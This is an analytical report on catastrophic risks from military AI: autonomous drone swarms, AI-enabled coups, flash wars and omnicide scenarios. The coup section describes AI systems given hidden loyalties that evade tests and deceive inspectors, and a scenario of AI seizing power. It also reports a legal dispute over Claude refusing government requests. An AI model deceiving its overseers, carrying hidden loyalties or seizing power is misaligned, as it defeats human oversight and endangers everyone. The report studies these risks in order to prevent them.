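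Choussat notes that fist-sized reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous weapons are now at the front in Ukraine, and he thinks the only remaining obstacle to a small, fully autonomous killer drone is the work of combining existing technologies. This somewhat weakens the argument of a sceptic who commented on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. The sceptic observed that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were neither easy to make nor very useful.

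### When a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, accepts that the film is fiction but thinks its central worry is justified. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, he argues that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He defines a swarm as several drones that work together towards a shared objective, and calls it fully autonomous if the drones move and choose targets by themselves.

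The first of his two reasons is scale. An attacker could pass any casualty threshold a government sets for mass destruction by adding more drones. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, and Kallenborn says that many armed drones could certainly cause mass casualties. Companies have since flown more than 10,000 in light shows. However, those drones follow preplanned routes through empty sky, which is far easier than searching for people who are trying to hide or shoot back.

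Kallenborn's other reason is that swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. People cannot supervise each of thousands of drones, so a large swarm has to make decisions autonomously. It would have to recognise whether someone was armed, wounded or surrendering, perhaps through smoke or trees. Kallenborn thinks this may require close to human-level AI. He wrote before the large recent advances in AI, so his doubt that such systems would arrive soon deserves less weight now.

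Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under two treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space. Governments could also apply the export controls and other measures they use against chemical and biological weapons. Some critics doubt that the category is useful. The US government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapons of mass destruction", and they say the term wrongly implies that all such weapons are equally dangerous.

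That criticism matters here because a weapon can cause mass destruction without coming close to causing human extinction. One threshold Kallenborn mentions is 1,000 casualties, and the world's population is more than 8 million times that. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the description of a talk he gave, compares swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and, possibly, small nuclear weapons. Kallenborn writes that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons.

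When Turchin wrote, there was little evidence from combat. The closest case was an attack on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018. Turchin reports 31 homemade drones and millions of dollars of damage, but Kallenborn counts ten drones and says both sides had strong reasons to exaggerate or lie.

### How many drones countries make

The war in Ukraine has provided far more evidence. Its most common armed drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from an on-board camera. Ukraine made only about 3,000 drones of all kinds in February 2022, according to an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026) estimate that Ukraine made about 4 million in 2025 and will make 5 or 6 million in 2026.

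Ukrainian officials give higher figures, but these often refer to what factories could make. In January, the country's security council claimed a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky has claimed 10 million drones of all types, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. Purchases have grown fast. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports an almost 3.7-fold rise, but this covers only deliveries to the ministry, which gave no total.

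Estimates for Russia vary even more. Its first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, says manufacturers can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). That would be about 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia plans to make 7.3 million in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026). But TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026), also citing Ukrainian intelligence, puts Russian output at only 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. Russia does not publish detailed figures. TechRadar puts Chinese output at about 2 million a year, nearly all for civilian use.

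Together, these estimates put the three countries' production in 2026 at about 8 million to 19 million drones a year. At those rates, making one for each person would take about 425 to 1,000 years. Turchin thought factories might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but actual production is far below that.

But current output is a poor guide to the more distant future. If production started at 19 million drones a year and doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 8.2 billion in the ninth year. Few industries sustain such growth for long without buyers, and armies want only enough drones to defeat their enemies, which is a far smaller number. Ukraine also still imports many components, so its production depends on foreign factories.

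The war also shows that it takes many drones to kill people who are on their guard. Világgazdaság calculates that a year of Russian production at the claimed rate would provide about six drones for each of Ukraine's 900,000 soldiers, yet the Ukrainian army is still fighting. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, said that drones had struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026 and helped kill or badly wound about 167,000 soldiers. That is about one serious casualty for every five successful strikes, before counting the drones that missed. Many of the strikes were against equipment and nobody can easily verify the figures, but they imply far less than one death per drone.

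### How much the machines decide

A force that could kill billions would have to work without a pilot for each drone. Most drones in Ukraine still have one. Choussat reports that people usually steer small attack drones by radio or fibre-optic cable, and an AI may take over only for the last part of the flight. Some weapons rely less on a pilot, such as the Russian V2U, which he describes as semi-autonomous. Britain recently signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop AI drone swarms using battlefield data, according to The Kyiv Independent.

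Choussat argues that militaries have a reason to keep human drone pilots, because people are still better than autonomous drones at telling friend from enemy and finding a vehicle's weak points. Soldiers camouflage themselves and set out decoys, and both sides often use similar equipment, so an autonomous drone might attack its own army.

He argues that this reason would not restrain someone who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately, because the drones would need much less judgement if it didn't matter whom they hit. He thinks that weapons able to threaten a whole city this way are close, and that ethics and other military priorities hold them back more than engineering does. Nobody has shown such a system in use, and his argument relies on combining abilities that engineers have demonstrated separately. The argument is still a serious one about cities, but extinction would require the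 same system to work in every city, village and forest, against people who knew about the first attack.

### How well defences work

Some drones fail to arrive 75 per cent of the time because of jamming, guns, missiles, nets and other drones that hunt them, as well as their own limits. This does not mean that defence is winning, since Choussat says that drones cause 80 per cent of casualties in the war even though only a minority get through.

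Jamming has been the most important defence against drones, but it does not work on a drone that needs no radio link. Defending can also cost more than attacking. The United States has spent millions of dollars to shoot down Iranian drones that cost tens of thousands. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against, and Turchin expects defences to lag because each is developed in response to an existing weapon.

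But defenders can mass-produce cheap drones too. British factories are to make thousands of Ukraine's Octopus interceptors, which destroy other drones in flight. People also adapt without new technology. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. Drones have made the front line extremely dangerous, but soldiers on both sides still live there by digging in, hanging nets and moving less.

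Civilians have less training and equipment than soldiers, and no country could protect every street. An attack on one unprepared city might therefore kill a far larger share of people than drones do at the front. A worldwide attack would have to do this nearly everywhere at once or continue for months while the survivors improvised defences.

### Robots on the ground

A reusable robot that could open doors and search buildings would overcome some of the limits of flying drones. Armed ground robots exist but are far less developed than flying drones. Kallenborn noted that states' existing autonomous weapons were mostly stationary and defensive, such as South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret. In Ukraine, ground robots mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded, usually under remote control, though some have guns. The analyst in ChinaTalk calls ground robots a booming industry.

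Armed drones and robots have already changed some battles. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used ground robots and flying drones to capture Russian soldiers without sending in infantry. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes a mission in which soldiers held up cardboard signs to surrender to the drones above them, and the commander was most pleased that he had not lost any infantrymen. People planned and directed the operation. Ground robots are also vulnerable, and Fedorov's list of targets that drones have struck includes Russian ground robots.

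Humanoid robots could in principle use stairs, vehicles and tools made for people. They can walk, run and handle objects, but have done so mostly in factories and demonstrations, and their batteries usually last only a few hours. No army is known to have a fighting force of them. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put world production at perhaps 10,000 a year and the price of the best models at about $100,000, though smaller ones already cost much less. Turchin's limit of $100 billion would buy a million of the best models, or one for every 8,200 people, but making them at the 2025 rate would take a century.

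MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the price of robots to fall by about 97.5 per cent if production reaches a billion a year. To reach that scale, robots would probably have to build most new robots. Until then, a robot army would depend on people to charge, repair and supply it. Those people could refuse or run away, and an attacker who meant to kill everyone would need their help until almost everyone else was dead.

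## How robot forces could let a few people rule everyone

A ruler can control people without killing them, so a robot force far too small to cause extinction might still be large enough to subjugate them. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or leave their posts. Obedient robots could do much of this work without anyone's consent.

### Refusal as a check on power

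On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home. The next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the Russian parliament building, and thousands of people gathered to protect it. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to lead the assault, and several army commanders held back or sided with Yeltsin. The coup collapsed on 21 August. These officers had reason to exaggerate their resistance afterwards, but the plotters failed to take the building even though they included the heads of the army, the KGB and the police.

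Doubt about whether forces will obey can be enough to prevent a crackdown. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, where thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty, and local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm. The local leadership let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

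Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The government replaced him, and his army took part in the killing. Sometimes an official's refusal may matter only because the public learns of it. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned when President Nixon told them to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon from office.

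Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. They accept that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try this, but make no claim about how many of them would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person who seizes power starts out with much smaller aims.

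### Machines loyal to one leader

The first danger they describe can begin without a plot to seize power. As tension with a rival country rises, the army hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, perhaps to close the legislature, and enough of the robots carry it out.

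A similar change could happen in civilian government. A popular president might replace officials with AI systems that put the president's instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. The systems could help the president watch opponents, censor critics and find legal ways to weaken the courts, even if the army were still human.

Davidson and colleagues expect scrutiny to make such loyalty harder to introduce, particularly in the armed forces. They doubt scrutiny would always be enough, because leaders have legitimate authority to give orders and an obvious interest in systems that follow them. In a war or other emergency, people may also accept a poorly tested system because they think delay is more dangerous.

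### Hidden loyalties

A system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. This would probably start inside an AI company, long before any army bought its products. Suppose the company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive, who tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. That generation helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on. Other firms use the company's AI to design military robots, which pass their security tests and serve normally until the executive orders them to seize power.

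A secretly loyal system would need much more than a backdoor, which makes a system behave abnormally when it receives a few chosen inputs. It would have to pursue its master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception as basic and easy to discover. Creating it also takes a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably notice. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far AI companies automate their own research.

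Tests for hidden loyalties will improve too, and might keep pace. But if one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, outside inspectors would have to examine it with weaker tools, perhaps without full access to the model or its training data.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The third danger begins when one AI project pulls well ahead of the others, and it can arise even if no army has deployed robots. A project could gain such a lead because of rising costs, a government decision to merge projects, or AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did before. A project a few months ahead could then have a very large lead in capability.

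Davidson and colleagues estimate how much work such a project could command. They expect the largest AI company to have about 10^23 computing operations per second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, dividing the first number by the second gives the number of human-equivalent workers:

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million

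10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion

The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. The calculation also assumes that AI will be as capable as a human when it uses the same amount of computation, which is the most contested part of the argument.

A few executives or officials might keep the full abilities of advanced AI systems to themselves, citing security. They could then use the systems to hack an army's robots, disabling some and taking over others. This would be easier if one project's AI had designed most of the robots and reused the same software, because a single flaw could affect many of them. A company with automated factories might also secretly build its own force. Today that would take many workers a long time, and any of them could alert the authorities.

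AI could also help with a coup that used human soldiers. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army relies on, so that it tells everyone the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Soldiers could still refuse to take part, but each would think he was the only one opposed.

The three dangers can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workers openly obey him can use them to create hidden loyalties, and a president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal robots into the army.

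### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend measures for developers and governments. Most of these help against more than one danger, but they can be grouped by the main danger each addresses.

| Danger | What developers would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and put the same limits in government contracts | Ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup, and ban partisan use of government AI |
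| Hidden loyalties | Let independent teams inspect models, training data and code, with security that binds senior executives too | Buy military AI from several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Share abilities, and information about them, with several independent parties | Build expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and avoid a single central project unless other risks require it |

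They suggest that companies keep records of sensitive research for later review or require several people to approve the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that countries spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democracies.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might be able to cancel many of these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that one person cannot remove them all, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. They also think powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who would end up in control.

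### Why such rule might last

Many dictatorships have ended because the army stopped obeying, the ruling group split after a leader's death, or the government could no longer pay its supporters. Robot forces would make some of these endings less likely.

A new dictator usually has to win over the soldiers and police who served the last one. Robots would not need persuading, and their software could be copied into new robots for as long as people or machines maintained them. The ruler could also replace human allies, who might become rivals. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. However, human rulers would still die, and their heirs might fight over who commanded the robots. Unclear instructions could also split the force. If the rulers instead told the robots to carry on without a human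 successor, AI would rule, even though people had chosen this.

Surveillance has always taken a lot of labour. The East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. AI could read messages and follow movements at much lower cost, and would let governments fully use legal powers they now lack the staff to exercise. Martin points out that people might accept this surveillance for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons, and then be unable to end it.

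A ruler with robot workers would also depend less on the population's labour and taxes, so strikes would lose much of their force. Davidson and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil or minerals, where governments that do not rely on taxpayers tend to be less accountable to them. Oil states still need many people to run them, so full automation would make a ruler considerably less dependent on the population than oil wealth does.

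All this could make a dictatorship last in one country without bringing humanity under its control. Other states could oppose it, and people abroad might help its opponents. Davidson and colleagues think a dictatorship could rule indefinitely only if it dominated the world, or perhaps if there were lasting treaties between states not to interfere with one another. They argue that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might dominate the world by stopping others from developing advanced AI, by inventing decisive weapons or through much faster economic growth.

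Martin rates worldwide totalitarian rule as moderately to highly severe but not very plausible. He notes that totalitarian states are rare, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarian government is more likely. He calls these ratings first impressions, but they reflect a difficulty with the argument. A small group would have to seize power, then dominate every other state, and then keep its machines under control for generations. Evidence that a group could seize power doesn't show that it could do the rest.

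### From subjugation to extinction

A ruler who no longer needed the population would have one less reason to keep people alive, but that alone would not give him a reason to kill them. He might want them as subjects or not care about them. If he did not care, he could still cause their deaths by taking farmland or energy for other purposes, and people with no power could not stop him. This would lead to extinction only if the neglect or killing reached even those who could feed themselves in remote places.

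Humanity would not be extinct while the rulers and their families were alive. For extinction to happen, they would also have to die or be too few to sustain a population. That might happen if they wanted everyone dead, including themselves, if they made a fatal mistake that nobody could challenge, or if the robots attacked them. Subjugation by a small group could therefore make extinction easier, but most of the cause would still have to be something else.

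### Testing the argument

The people who supply, repair and operate today's robots could refuse to do so, just as soldiers can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues respond that they are discussing a time when AI can also do physical work. They cite an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 once production grows. They acknowledge that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

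This objection applies less to a coup than to permanent rule. A coup may be over in a day, before empty batteries or a mechanics' strike make much difference. Ruling for decades would require the whole supply chain to keep running, so a regime that still needed human technicians would have to bargain with them or force them to work.

Other armed services, police forces and states would have their own weapons, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter does not need to defeat them all. Coups succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with very few troops. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the army stayed out because soldiers feared bloodshed, were confused or believed the plotters had already won.

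These cases give the argument only limited support. France sent troops to Gabon and restored the president within days, which shows that a stronger outside power can reverse a coup. The small coups also worked because other soldiers hesitated, and robots under a loyal general's command might not. Plotters would then need to disable those robots or persuade the general to hold them back. The authors recommend dividing control of military AI among several commanders because this would make both harder.

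The most direct answer is to build robots that refuse unlawful orders. A well-designed robot might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, and every copy would refuse together. Davidson and colleagues want this but explain why it is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what is lawful. A robot may have only the information its commander gives it, and the commander can lie. He might also use a powerful AI to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

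Somebody also has to decide how a machine should interpret unclear rules. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people gain too much power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on an unforeseen loophole. The paper recommends testing systems against a very large number of unusual cases before deployment. This would reduce such failures but wouldn't settle who should write the rules.

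### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

That question became a legal dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned the use of its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

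In March, the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August, a federal court in California struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

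The courts were applying different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too. The majority also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public advocacy.

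According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court's majority found this fear reasonable. But if an army will not accept the risk that its machines refuse orders, it cannot have robots that reliably refuse to take part in a coup.

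The Department has a serious case, because an elected government answers for how its army fights, and a company that can decide which operations its software will support has considerable power itself. Company leaders are also among the people Davidson and colleagues most suspect might attempt a coup. However, while a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit a coup, it would let the Department judge first what is lawful. Neither court decided whether armies should have fully autonomous weapons.

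The dispute also exposes a weakness in the proposed safeguards. Davidson and colleagues give technically enforced terms of service as an example of a limit that a leader cannot remove alone. The Department did not remove Anthropic's terms, but it could stop using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson says in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that it has. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one company's hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects. Limits that applied to every supplier would require legislation or an agreement among the companies.

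Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to decline, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

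## How rivalry between states could lead to use

Leaders could help cause both a war and human extinction without wanting either. They may arm because a rival might, go to war more readily because machines would do the fighting, and let software make decisions because people are too slow. Two automated forces could then trigger attacks by each other before anyone could stop them.

### Arming because a rival might

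A government cannot be certain what its rivals are building or what they intend. If it holds back while a rival arms, it may lose a war or have to give in to threats. If it arms, the rival sees the new weapons and faces the same choice. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Both sides might prefer that neither armed, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

Secrecy makes the dilemma worse. When the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme, it may have been racing against an American one that no longer existed.

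Governments can make the same mistake about autonomous weapons. Satellite images can show how many ships and aircraft a rival has, but not how autonomous its drones are, because that depends on their software. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about this. A cautious government may therefore assume that a rival's drones are more autonomous than they are, and build its own to match. The researchers count at least 24 models of loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, in 16 countries. They also report that China and Russia aim to begin automating their armed forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

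An arms race need not end in war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never went to war with each other. But both expected a war to destroy their own cities, and the prospect of losing machines is a much weaker deterrent.

### When fewer soldiers are at risk

A government that starts a war usually faces political backlash when its soldiers die. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons reduce this backlash and so make wars more likely. Their argument does not require AI that surpasses people. They also grant the optimistic assumption that the machines kill no more civilians than human soldiers would.

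When a strong state attacks a weak one with robots, fewer of its own troops die, so it faces less opposition at home. The weaker state can no longer deter an invasion by threatening to kill soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equally strong states, small clashes may become more common, and one of them could grow into a larger war. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian leaders would also find it harder to learn what the machines had done.

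Robots could therefore reduce the deaths in each war and still increase total deaths. If they halved the deaths in a typical war but the number of wars tripled, total deaths would rise by half.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether governments are more willing to fight when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Having no pilot on board made it easier to avoid a fight. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous casualties, so deaths do not always restrain a government. The argument that lower risk to soldiers encourages war is strongest for limited wars far from the attacker's own territory. A war between major powers would still put their cities at risk,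 however few soldiers they sent.

### Handing decisions to machines

A person who has to approve every shot may be too slow to stop a missile that arrives within seconds. Navies accepted this decades ago, and many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Large swarms create a similar problem because nobody can supervise thousands of drones one by one. If one side removes the delay for human approval, the other has a reason to do the same.

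Faster decisions also leave less time to notice mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the British jet as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, but an automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

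*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover drones. Human control can also become a formality. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control, but increasingly describes someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

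### Flash wars

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or enlarge by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Nobody has observed one. The idea comes from the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, an investment fund used a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the value of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them with one another. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones share index fell as low as about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, with much of that fall happening within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their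 losses.

US regulators gave this account, though others dispute how much the fund contributed. According to the regulators, the programs followed their owners' instructions, and the damage came from how the programs interacted.

Two armies could interact in a similar way. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with a counterattack 1.5 times as large. The tenth reply would be about 58 times as large as the original attack (1.5^10), and if replies came a minute apart, leaders would have ten minutes to intervene before the fighting reached that size. If each reply were only 0.8 times as large, the tenth would be about a tenth of the original, and the clash would die out. One restrained side might be enough to stop the escalation. If one side replied at 1.5 times and the other at 0.6, each pair of replies would shrink the fighting by 10 per cent, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

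The comparison with the stock market fails in several respects, most of which make a war harder to stop. Nobody has the authority to pause two armies the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most absurd trades of 6 May, but deaths are irreversible. An attack tends to provoke another, while low prices attract buyers and so help a market to recover. Trading programs interact every day, which lets their owners learn from small failures, but the software of rival armies might interact for the first time in a crisis.

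Other differences between automated trading and drone warfare are more reassuring. Trades take microseconds, but drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of power and ammunition. A trading firm can profit from being the fastest, while a government that wants to avoid war has good reason to build in delays. A flash war might therefore begin quickly and then slow to the speed of the vehicles, giving leaders some time to talk. They would need to use that time well, because their forces might already have killed people on both sides.

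### Who intends the killing

In a flash war, leaders would have programmed weapons to kill some people without wanting to kill everyone. If nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman still count the deaths as intentional. They borrow this from the law of murder, where a person who sets out to kill one victim and also kills others may be responsible for all the deaths.

Their taxonomy covers omnicide, which they define as the killing of all or almost all humans, so it includes events short of extinction. It classifies cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who.

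| Who intended to kill | Example scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
| A state | Automated border forces escalate a conflict into a world war |
| An institution, such as a company | Robotics companies fight governments, and one releases a disease |
| An individual or small group | People who want humanity dead use simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack |
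| An AI system | AI systems take power, build an economy that does not need people, and use living things, including humans, as raw material |

An event that fits several rows of the taxonomy belongs in the highest of them. The taxonomy can classify any omnicide involving AI, but that doesn't show how likely each kind is. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the scenarios for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't assign probabilities to them.

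### A war between drone fleets

In the scenario of rivalry between states, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power reduces the need to import energy. Countries trade less, so they have less to lose if relations break down. They replace soldiers with drones, and AI systems take over command because people cannot coordinate tens of millions of machines.

Leaders then write "red lines" into the software. If a rival crosses one, the drones attack without waiting for an order. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. Eventually a small violation triggers an excessive response, which crosses another line and triggers an even larger response. The rules are hard to reverse, and leaders fear that backing down would look weak. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the war spreads until almost everyone is dead.

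Parts of this have precedents. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to turn the German army east against Russia and avoid a war with France. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible because the plan and its railway timetables sent most of the troops west. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts people still had to take the final step.

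Leaders also announce red lines to look firm, but they can change their minds. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 not to use chemical weapons. When Syria used them in 2013, he accepted a deal to remove them instead of attacking. Critics said this damaged American credibility. A leader who wanted to avoid that criticism might see an advantage in automatic retaliation, because a rival would have less reason to doubt the threat.

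No country is known to have given up the power to call off such an attack, and no war has come close to killing everyone. The last part of the scenario is also the least explained. Drones built to guard a border and destroy other drones might not be able to find people in every remote valley, and fighting would use up the fleets and wreck the factories that supplied them. A leader whose population was dying would have less reason to worry about looking weak. An automated war is more plausible as the start of a conflict than as a complete route to extinction. It could become much deadlier if it led desperate governments to use nuclear or biological weapons.

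### A war between companies and governments

The scenario for institutions begins with robotics companies that can mine, manufacture goods and defend themselves without outside help. Legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate them. Many employees resign, but those who distrust the government stay and become loyal to their employers.

Then spy drones from an authoritarian country approach one company's buildings. The company destroys them and attacks drone bases in that country without permission. The company's own government sends in the police, and the company responds with a secret cyberattack meant to distract the government and turn it against the foreign enemy. The government discovers that the company was responsible and uses military force against it. Robotics companies elsewhere fear the same treatment, and fighting breaks out in many countries.

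In one scenario, a company secretly develops a biological weapon, along with a vaccine for its staff. After a government attacks another company, the first company releases the disease worldwide and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for its own safety. The bargaining fails and most people die.

Companies have had armies before. The East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and conquered much of India. In June 2023, the Russian mercenary company Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, but turned back the same day after making a deal. Both forces relied on human soldiers, and Wagner depended on the Russian state for money and weapons. The scenario's companies need neither human soldiers nor state support, because by 2027 they have humanoid robots that can do almost any human job, which is far beyond what today's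 robots can do.

No company is known to have released a contagious disease as a weapon. A state or a rival could seize the vaccine or make its own, and a company that wanted to bargain would have more to offer before the release than after it. Even if everything else happened as described, the vaccinated employees would survive, so the scenario might not cause extinction, though it would be an omnicide by Critch and Tsimerman's definition. The scenario still shows how a group that wanted only to protect itself could use a weapon that seems useful only to people who want everyone dead.

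### Language models as national leaders

Critch and Tsimerman imagine AI making military decisions, and researchers have begun to test how current models would make them. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the first of the main experiments, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each simulation had eight invented nations, all played by the same language model. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, the nations chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations started calmly, while others started after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them they were in a simulation.

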